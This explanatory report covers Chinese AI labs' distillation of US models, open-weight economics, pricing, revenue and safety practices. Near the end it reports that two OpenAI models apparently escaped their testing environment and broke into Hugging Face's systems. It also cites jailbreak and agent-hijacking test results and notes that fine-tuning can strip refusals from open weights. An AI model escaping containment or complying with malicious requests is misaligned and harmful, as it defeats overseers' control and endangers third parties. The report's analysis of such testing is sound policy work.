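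Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and that labs routinely distil their own models, but it objects to companies distilling other labs' models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both contractually restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, but breaking a contract isn't the same as breaking the law. A commentary published on Huxiu argues that Anthropic's phrase "distillation attack" groups together breach of contract, fraudulent accounts and the transfer of users' data. Separating these is useful, but it also weakens the Chinese government's reply, because a company can use a normal technique and still gain access to the teacher model by fraud.

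The investment firm Sequoia Capital reports that the US lab Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, so this use was legal. The example supports the ministry's claim that US and Chinese companies learn from each other, but not its charge of double standards, because Thinking Machines had permission.

Chinese newspapers have pointed to Moonshot's published research. *美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026), an article in the state science newspaper 科技日报, cites K3's new attention design and its efficiency gains. Moonshot can't have copied these from Claude's answers, which don't reveal Claude's internal design. But original research doesn't rule out distillation, because a lab can design its own model and still train it on another model's answers.

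### The main reason or one of several

Reuters quotes a US official as saying Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap between Chinese and US models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous and gave no figures. The US government was pressing China to act, and people close to the developers have reason to defend their work.

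Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can save a lab several times the compute, but probably not ten times. By Liang Wenfeng's figures, DeepSeek's compute is about two years behind a US lab's, assuming the US lab's compute grows 4.5-fold a year, yet V4 Pro was only eight months behind. To make up the other 16 months, DeepSeek would have needed to use its compute about seven times as efficiently (4.5 to the power of 16/12). If distillation provided a factor of three, other improvements would have to provide about 2.5. Distillation could then be the largest of several factors, so both estimates could be right. But this calculation relies on Liang's doubtful compute figure, and Anthropic recorded far less use of Claude by DeepSeek than by the other labs.

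Comparisons between Chinese companies give mixed evidence on how much distillation helps. According to Huxiu, ByteDance banned distillation because TikTok had taught it about political risk. The agencies didn't name ByteDance, and Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, which they did name, have done better than ByteDance in official tests, probably with less compute. That supports the US official's view, although ByteDance's Seed division has also lost many researchers. MiniMax is evidence against that view, because its models have not done as well as Moonshot's despite nearly four times as many recorded exchanges.

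If distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed, as the official claims, it must have become more useful or more common, because Chinese labs were already distilling in 2024. Anthropic's counts did rise in 2026, though perhaps partly because the company got better at detection. Lambert thinks the benefit of distillation is shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that a teacher model's answers mostly help at the start of post-training, especially in a new subject. A long stage of reinforcement learning follows, in which the student model has to generate its own attempts. Because that stage now contributes more of the final ability, he sees distillation as useful but not crucial. His account of the training process is more convincing than a claim based on traffic alone.

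### Whether a distilling lab can lead

Some people on both sides of the dispute assume that a distilled model can't surpass the model it was distilled from. Some Americans conclude that Chinese labs will always trail US labs. 科技日报 compares distillation to copying homework and concludes that K3 is too good to have been made that way.

Both conclusions are too strong. Suppose a teacher model writes correct programs 60% of the time. A developer can run the programs and discard the faulty ones, so that the student model trains only on correct examples. The developer can also use one teacher for mathematics and another for coding, then train the student further on its own attempts. Lambert cites Claude Sonnet, which was once better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. Kimi K3's first place in WebDev Arena shows that a Chinese lab can lead in one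 field, whether or not it used distillation.

Leading in every field is harder. A lab can't learn from a model until it has access, and then it needs time to collect answers and train on them. Epoch AI points out that a new training run might take three months, during which the leading labs keep improving. Those labs can also withhold their best models. A lab that relied mainly on answers from US models would therefore stay behind unless US progress stalled, but one that used them to save money and spent the savings on its own research could eventually get ahead.

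The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback from losing access to US models, worst for independent labs. Large firms have other data, such as ByteDance's videos and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices.

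### What Kimi K3's scores show

K3 does well on general tests but poorly at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. The Decoder sees this as support for the distillation charge, since Anthropic blocks many requests for exploits. The official testers turned off the US models' safeguards, so they could measure skills that a distilling lab could hardly have seen.

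This pattern would also appear if Moonshot had focused on coding and office work. Chinese models have also been weak in subjects that US labs don't block. GLM-5.2 was far behind on a private test of rewriting programs, and V4 Pro was far behind on abstract puzzles. Uneven scores are weak evidence for or against distillation if it is used to explain weaknesses both where Claude refuses to help and where it helps freely.

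Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to contribute much to K3's abilities, and he notes that the strongest models are often not the best teachers. K3 could still have learned from older versions of Claude. The timing argument doesn't apply to K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot had three more months to post-train it.

GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on exploits, is a more informative case. If Claude's safeguards worked, Zhipu must have trained this skill on something other than Claude's outputs. It could plausibly have used its own reinforcement learning, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. But it could also have used another US model or got past the safeguards.

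### Telling distillation from independent progress

Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. Such responses are therefore a useful sign of that training, but they don't show how much it contributed to a model's abilities.

A lab could measure how much its own model gained from US models' answers by training two copies of the same base model, one with those answers and one without. It would give both the same amount of reinforcement learning and compare their scores on private tests. No accused company has published such a comparison for a flagship model, and it would have little reason to publish an embarrassing result. Outside auditors could at least check where the post-training data came from.

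US countermeasures may provide a cruder test. The agencies advised US labs to share information about suspected distillation and subtly alter the answers they give to suspects. If this works, new models from Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba should lose ground to ByteDance's Seed models, assuming ByteDance has kept to its ban. The comparison would have to account for how much the new limits on rented chips hurt each company. If the three companies keep pace with Seed anyway, they probably depended on US models less than Washington believes.

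## Whether open weights and low prices can pay

Most Chinese developers publish their weights, so a lab that wants to learn from a Chinese model seldom needs fraudulent accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. They have far more chips for serving customers than Chinese developers do, and token sales help pay for the research behind the models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, adds that US labs treat their training methods and data as trade secrets. Chinese developers are giving away the kind of product that US labs charge most for, and most of their reasons for doing so don't involve earning money directly.

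### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

The most practical reason to release weights is to win foreign customers. A US company that sends its code to a server in Beijing has to trust whoever runs the server, but if it downloads the weights, it can keep its data on machines it chooses. Airbnb said that its Chinese models were all open and ran through "approved U.S.-based service providers", Gordon reports. Congress is looking into Airbnb's and Cursor's use of Chinese models anyway. Downloading the weights doesn't settle every doubt, because nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code.

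Chinese developers need foreign customers because they earn so little at home. A January 2026 article, *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*, calls revenue from Chinese consumers negligible and Chinese companies "notoriously stingy". It cites a count of more than 500 Chinese models on offer in September 2025, up from 14 two years earlier. With so many competitors, a startup gives up little domestic revenue by making its model free, and the free model advertises the company abroad. Moonshot also buys ordinary advertising, including a billboard for Kimi that an investor saw south of San Francisco's airport in August 2026, according to 虎嗅's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026).

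Chinese labs are also short of chips. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that openness came from private companies adapting to scarce hardware, not from a grand strategy. Overseas cloud companies run the models and bear much of the cost. Kimi K3 fits this account. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new users because it lacked computing power. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that a lab short of chips can still spread its influence through other companies' hardware. Moonshot loses nothing when another company serves users it has no capacity for, but it will lose business to those companies once it has spare chips.

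Outsiders can improve open models too, for example by fine-tuning them, which means giving them a short extra round of training for a particular use. The Decoder reports that 63% of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, started from a Chinese model. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. But a company that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers doesn't automatically tell Alibaba how well it worked. Sharing research methods probably helps developers more. Moonshot built K3 with a version of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, and DeepSeek can study what Moonshot added.

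Liang Wenfeng's main argument for openness is that exchanging ideas raises the odds that someone, not necessarily DeepSeek, will reach AGI. US labs can use published ideas too, so openness could improve the world's odds while reducing DeepSeek's chance of being first. That would bother Liang less than it would bother a founder who was racing. ChinaTalk notes that he seems to assume AGI itself will be open.

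Openness may also help with hiring. In his 2024 interview, Liang said that researchers feel a sense of achievement when others follow their work, and that sharing it earns a company respect. But rivals can also see from published papers whom to hire, and DeepSeek lost researchers to ByteDance and Xiaomi.

A large firm can use free models to sell something else, as Alibaba does by using Qwen to attract cloud customers. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* points out that Alibaba's model platform also carries GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models and charges for their tokens, so Alibaba also earns money from its competitors' open models.

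Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) lists five factors behind the open releases, including political aims such as gaining geopolitical influence and undermining US labs' revenue, and says state-led finance helps cover the cost. Luong reports that Beijing subsidises access to models and that some provinces have offered to halve data centres' electricity bills. This support makes openness easier to afford, but competition probably matters more, since Baidu defended closed models until DeepSeek released R1.

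### How an open-weight developer earns money

An Epoch AI report from autumn 2026 finds that Chinese developers earn money from consumer apps, API access, custom systems for businesses and governments, licence fees, and gains to their older businesses. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, by 张, summarises the report. Gross margin in the table is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of serving customers, but not research costs.

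| Source of income | Example | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| API | DeepSeek's V4 models | 70–80%, estimated |
| API | Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 24.6% |
| Installation on customers' own systems | Zhipu, 2025 | 48.8% |
| Consumer apps | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 4.7% |
| API and business services | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 69.4% |

Open weights make API access harder to sell, because anyone with enough chips can offer the same model. On 26 August 2026, Zhipu put GLM-5.3-Flash on the OpenRouter marketplace at half price and published the weights. Other companies were offering the model within hours. By 15 September, 26 competitors offered it, eight of them at lower prices than Zhipu, and Zhipu's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter had fallen from 88% to 22%. Total use of the model rose 17%, but the number of tokens Zhipu processed per day fell 70%.

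A developer can delay this competition by selling access first and publishing the weights later. Moonshot waited about ten days with K3, and Tencent waited 16 days with Hy4. During that time the developer is the only seller, and interest in the model is probably at its highest.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. DeepSeek's recurring revenue is around $500 million, so if the estimate covered every customer, total spending would be over $6 billion a year. That seems high for such cheap models, so the estimate may cover only some sales channels.

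DeepSeek makes a profit on what it does sell. ChinaTalk cites a February 2025 analysis in which DeepSeek put R1's daily revenue at $562,027 and its profit at 545% of cost, or about 84% of revenue. DeepSeek calculated these figures as if every user paid full price, including those on the free chatbot, so its real profit was much lower. Still, the analysis shows that an efficient model can be sold cheaply and leave a large margin on each token.

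Installation has a 48.8% margin, but it is labour-intensive and Zhipu has been moving away from it. It fell from about 74% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek earns nothing when a company installs its models without help, because its licence allows this for free.

Consumer apps have the lowest margin in the table. About 6% of MiniMax's app users paid in the first nine months of 2025, similar to the roughly 5% of ChatGPT users who pay. The main difference is price, since a standard plan for MiniMax's video generator Hailuo can cost as little as 55 yuan (about $8), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20.

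The companies' older businesses may gain the most from AI. ByteDance's video model Seedance has made short dramas much cheaper to produce. About 128,000 came out in China in the first quarter of 2026, over 95% of them made with AI, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025. Their makers find viewers by buying advertising on Douyin, which ByteDance owns. This spending peaked at about 120 million yuan a day, according to an industry insider. ByteDance can therefore profit from a model even if it charges little for its use.

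### Kimi K3's licence

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026 under a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and resell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot added a condition that companies selling access to models must sign a separate agreement with it if they have more than $20 million in annual revenue. A bank that uses K3 only for its own programmers doesn't need one.

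Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3. If a cloud company sold $100 million of access to K3, Moonshot would receive up to $30 million without using its own chips. If Moonshot sold the same access itself at Zhipu's 24.6% margin, it would keep $24.6 million. For a lab short of compute, licensing a model could be a better business than running an API.

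The condition may be hard to enforce. US copyright law normally requires a human author, and an automated process produces a model's weights, so Moonshot may have no copyright to license. It would also have to find out who sells access to K3 and how much they earn. The largest cloud providers are the easiest to identify. Zhipu has reportedly reached an agreement with one of them, Amazon, which added GLM-5.3 to its Bedrock service in October and will share the revenue. The companies haven't disclosed how they will split it.

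### Price per token and cost per task

Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable in July 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $10 in October. A programming job in which the model writes 200,000 tokens costs $10 with Fable and $2 with Kimi, not counting the charge for the text the model reads.

An engineer paid $60 an hour earns the $8 difference in eight minutes. If Kimi's work takes ten minutes longer to check, Kimi costs more overall. But a company that runs thousands of such jobs and checks them automatically saves most of the $8 on each one.

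Cost per finished task also depends on how many tokens a model uses and how much it has to reread. An agent sends the whole history of its work back to the model at each step. The developer can store the computation for text the model has already processed, which is called caching, and charge less for it. The US testers at CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap OpenAI model of similar ability, at these prices:

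| Price per million tokens, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

A task that requires reading 100,000 new tokens and writing 20,000 costs 24.4 cents with V4 Pro, the Chinese model, and 16.5 cents with GPT-5.4 mini, so V4 Pro is 48% more expensive. If an agent also rereads two million cached tokens during the task, V4 Pro costs 27.3 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 31.5 cents, so V4 Pro is 13% cheaper.

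In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than the model it was compared with, depending on the benchmark. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If a model solves half its tasks at 20 cents an attempt, each solved task costs 40 cents on average. Leaving out failures matters most when comparing a cheap model with a much stronger one.

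The top US models still cost far more per task. According to estimates from the research firm Rhodium Group, reported by Huxiu (虎嗅), a standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 with most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 with the strongest Claude models.

List prices can change quickly. The output price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro fell from $3.48 in the spring to about $0.87 in July. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that leading Chinese developers were turning to higher prices and commercial licences. DeepSeek raised its V4 prices on 17 August and began charging different rates at busy and quiet times, according to *DeepSeek涨价背后* (虎嗅, 2026). The different rates encourage customers to move less urgent jobs to hours when chips would otherwise be idle. Not all prices have risen since then, and Moonshot cut its price with K3.1 Pro. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou,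 2026) reports price cuts of up to 99% in the six months to November, but says at least one Chinese lab was betting on charging frontier prices.

### Who uses Chinese models

From 2 to 8 November 2026, Chinese models handled 116 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, or 55%. This was their 28th consecutive week ahead of US models there, according to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI* (2026).

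Some of these weekly counts seem to be incomplete. For a week in October, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for US ones, out of 172 trillion, which leaves nearly 40% unexplained. The five most popular Chinese models made up 81.8 trillion of the Chinese total, so the count probably includes only models near the top of the ranking.

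OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Tencent says its WorkBuddy agent uses over 100 trillion tokens a day, about as many in two days as OpenRouter handles in a week. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily, while large companies are more likely to buy directly from Anthropic or through their usual cloud provider.

Even on OpenRouter, customers spend most of their money on models from outside China. According to 智通财经's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026), the brokerage CLSA estimated that Chinese models had about 65% of the tokens but 30% of the spending in September. By that estimate, customers paid about 77% less per token for Chinese models than for the rest. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12% of the tokens but roughly half of the spending.

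Some US companies have saved a lot by switching to Chinese models. Lindy, a San Francisco startup with 25 staff, was spending more on AI than on wages. In June it replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4 as its default model, and it says its AI costs fell by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower responses. Coinbase halved its AI spending by making GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 its engineers' defaults, without lowering anyone's usage limit.

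US companies still spend little on open models. *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (吕, 2026) reports a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures of nearly 400 people in charge of AI at US companies. Open models accounted for only 4% of these companies' total spending on models. Of the money spent on open models, 89% went to Chinese ones (Kimi had 61%, DeepSeek 15% and GLM 11%), which is about 3.6% of the total. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, though the finding that Chinese models dominate open-model spending doesn't obviously help Anthropic.

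*Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, by the business-spending company Ramp, reports that only 5.8% of US businesses that paid for AI in June used platforms offering many models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp uses this share as a rough guide to the adoption of open and Chinese models, which it doesn't expect to spread widely among American businesses.

### Revenue and losses

Rhodium Group estimated in September 2026 that seven Chinese developers had combined annual recurring revenue of $10.7 billion from AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had about $105 billion, nearly ten times as much. The table combines figures from 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026) and China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The seventh Chinese company is Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video generator.

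| | Annual recurring revenue | Valuation as a multiple of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 21 | About 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34 | Not given |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Zhipu | $1.6–1.8 billion | 46 | About 26% |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | 50 | Not given |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | Not given | About 18% |
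| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 163 | About 45% |

The comparison depends on what counts as AI revenue. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover access to models. Alibaba's revenue from all its AI products in the September quarter was nearly $11 billion on an annualized basis. Counting all of that would bring the Chinese total to about $19 billion, still less than a fifth of the US figure. A fair comparison would then also add AI sales by Microsoft's and Google's clouds to the US figure.

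Zhipu's recurring revenue grew from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, which helps explain why investors pay more for a dollar of its revenue than for a dollar of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. MiniMax's multiple was lower: its market value in July was about 13 times the revenue in the table.

Zhipu and MiniMax both lost more than $10 for every dollar of revenue before they listed, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). MiniMax's losses have since shrunk relative to its revenue. 虎嗅 reports that for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, MiniMax had 17.9 cents left after direct costs and spent $2.50 on research. That is a loss of about $2.32 before marketing and administration. Zhipu's revenue has grown faster, but its gross margin of around 26% still leaves little to pay for research.

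A higher gross margin alone wouldn't make MiniMax profitable. Even at Anthropic's 65%, it would have lost $1.85 for every dollar of revenue. It needs several times as much revenue with roughly the same research spending, and low prices make that harder.

Chinese AI developers spend more than they earn, and investors cover the difference. Leading startups, including Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* concludes that further expansion probably depends on the stock market, and that more aggressive state investment would probably still focus on chips. US companies also spend more on AI than they earn from it, but the largest US cloud firms can borrow heavily on the bond market.

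### Premium models or a price war

Liang reportedly thinks that no model company can keep high margins and that only three or four Chinese developers will survive. ChinaTalk adds that he expects China to push down the price of intelligence as it did with manufactured goods.

US labs are betting that frontier AI will stay scarce and lucrative. The valuations that OpenAI and Anthropic hope for depend on this, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving 5% for the two labs.

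That 5% could still be worth more than the rest. 虎嗅 describes a developer in Dallas who pays $500 a month for Claude and ChatGPT to do his hardest planning and reviewing, and another $200 for Chinese models that do about 90% of the tasks. Each task he gives the US models therefore costs him over 20 times as much. Liang could be right about margins on routine work while Anthropic keeps high margins on hard problems.

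Anthropic's advantage lasts only as long as its models stay ahead. If Chinese models are four to eight months behind, something that only Fable can do today may be available at Kimi's price next summer. Anthropic would then have to release a better model or lower its price. A lasting slowdown in US progress would therefore threaten its margins more than another round of Chinese price cuts would.

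Liang's forecast of consolidation is plausible because each generation of models costs more to train and most developers are losing money. Baichuan and 01.AI have already given up on general models. However, Osawa reports that big companies from other industries were still entering the market in October, and Meituan and Xiaomi don't need their models to be profitable. Large firms could keep the market crowded long after investors stop funding the startups.

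If only three or four developers do survive, prices might not stay low, because markets with few sellers usually have higher prices. The Takshashila Institution says Chinese openness could end when the domestic industry consolidates. Liang's prediction about margins depends on at least one strong developer continuing to publish its weights, so that any cloud company can use them to undercut the other developers.

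Some large firms already keep their best models closed, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0, although Alibaba had closed earlier flagships too. Moonshot and Tencent still published the weights of their autumn flagships. Closing its best model would be riskier for Moonshot than for Alibaba, because Moonshot depends more on foreign developers, who might not have tried Kimi if they could only use it through a server in China.

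## What the developers say and do about safety

Publishing a model's weights is a safety decision as well as a commercial one, because the developer can't take back downloaded copies. In August 2026 Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's protections. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). OpenAI had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of GPT-2's weights in 2019.

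### Safety in the stated aims

Anthropic's mission is a safe transition to transformative AI, and OpenAI's is AGI that benefits everyone. Among the Chinese developers, Zhipu comes closest to these aims, since safety is one of the four parts of Tang Jie's two-year plan. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin mentioned fear of AGI in January, mainly to argue that such fear must not stop progress. ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang Wenfeng's four-hour meeting with DeepSeek's investors.

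At a meeting with investors, Liang talked about models that help build their successors but didn't mention the risk of losing control, which a US lab would normally raise at that point. The meeting is a poor guide to the company's views on danger, because the investors asked the questions and mostly wanted to know about chips and money. But Liang didn't avoid awkward subjects, and even told them that fixing hallucination wasn't a priority. His silence about losing control suggests that danger plays little part in how he plans DeepSeek's research. It is much weaker evidence of what his staff do.

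In their 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers warned that people could trick the model into giving dangerous instructions, and that further training could remove a public model's protections. They rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. An anonymous source has claimed that DeepSeek tests new models for dangerous capabilities without telling anyone outside the company. A forum post, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, relays this claim but puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests at less than one in five.

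### What binds the US labs

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Meta and xAI have similar documents. Each company names dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and describes a threshold for each. It then tests new models against these thresholds and promises extra safeguards for any model that crosses one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction.

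The companies write their own safety rules and can change them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The same four companies also gradually dropped their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's safety advisory group.

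California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but lets them set the thresholds. A federal order in June 2026 began to set up classified testing of models' cyber abilities. Taking part is voluntary, and no US agency is clearly responsible for decisions about model releases, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

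The labs have sometimes held back models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the general public, and in June it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models, It’s About Compute* reports that two OpenAI models escaped from their testing environment that summer, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Promises about releases do not prevent accidents during testing. The Future of Life Institute has advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely.

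### What the Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish a framework with risk thresholds by February 2025, and not to develop or release any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise, and that compliance among the other signatories was patchy. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still had found no published framework from Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

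In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including those three, signed a domestic pledge that an industry alliance organised with CAICT, a state research institute. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about their work. These are good practices, but the pledge doesn't specify any danger that would stop a release. The companies renewed it in July 2025 with slightly more about frontier risks, and AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the renewal.

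The nearest Chinese equivalent to a US lab's safety framework comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published one with Concordia AI in 2025, along with test results. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. But Asia Society found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging competitors.

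Some companies do more than their pledges suggest. In 2025 Alibaba published a report on how it aligns its models, attacks them to find weaknesses and screens their output, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The Future of Life Institute also credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. ByteDance set up a top-level department for AI data and safety in August 2026, but nearly all the work described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is about data, such as cleaning it and checking its quality.

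Asia Society reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of obeying the government's rules. Several people in the industry told its contributor that US chip controls make this worse, because labs short of compute test less thoroughly. The shortage may limit large-scale tests, but it doesn't explain why the companies have published no safety frameworks, because writing down a threshold requires no compute.

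### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded nine companies in July 2026. It averaged the grades given by seven outside experts, who looked at 37 indicators in six areas. One of the experts heads a Beijing safety institute. "Existential safety" in the table means a company's plans for preventing catastrophe from very advanced AI.

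| | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Zhipu | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F |

The index relies largely on what companies disclose, so a lab that tests carefully but publishes nothing scores badly. The institute also surveyed companies, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Not responding can't have mattered much, because Zhipu, which did respond, scored 0.88 out of 4.3 and Alibaba scored 0.87. The index also, questionably, grades companies on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself had organised,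 though this is only one of 37 indicators.

The reviewers thought Zhipu's and Alibaba's grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. They called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity". The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the GLM-5.3 delay, and it didn't grade Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance or Tencent.

### How well the safeguards work

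Tests of the models themselves also put OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. NIST reports that in 2025, when US testers at CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to get around models' refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on the US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In July 2026, the newsletter AI Under Heaven reported that the UK institute had found DeepSeek's cyber safeguards easy to get around.

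UK AISI and CAISI found a similar weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The US models ran without their safeguards, so the test doesn't show how much better those safeguards would have worked. Moonshot may have responded since. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Kimi was curbing offensive cyber use.

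The American testers have an interest in finding Chinese models unsafe, but Chinese testers have found problems too. In 2025 CAICT examined 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a state-affiliated think tank also found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

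Concordia AI scores 47 models from both countries on cyber, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* compares Concordia's results with jailbreaking research by the US organisation FAR.AI. In both sets of results, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to break, Google's and xAI's are easier, and Chinese models are easier still. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the difference between the countries disappears. The index shows a similar pattern, with xAI below both Zhipu and Alibaba. Concordia reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the field but that safety against loss of control had stagnated.

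### Why open weights are harder to control

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This training is stored in the model's weights, so someone who has them can train the model a little more and weaken the refusals while keeping most of its abilities. Developers also run separate programs on their servers to filter requests and answers, but people who run the model on their own machines don't have to install these filters. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that nobody can contain a model after its release, and recommends publishing weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

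Every request to a closed service goes through the company's computers, so the company can tighten a filter overnight, ban a customer or withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). No government could have blocked the use of an open model that people had already downloaded.

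GLM-5.3 shows that a delay can do little about this. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to the model card, the model's cyber skills grew faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of building an attack. Zhipu added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, trained it to refuse malicious tasks, and had vetted security partners evaluate it. Of those protections, only the refusal training comes with the weights, which Zhipu published on 28 August. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this permanent barrier with Zhipu's temporary one.

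Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only if an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to sell access to the model, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This might lead a large cloud company to add filters, but a criminal group could run the model on rented chips without a review.

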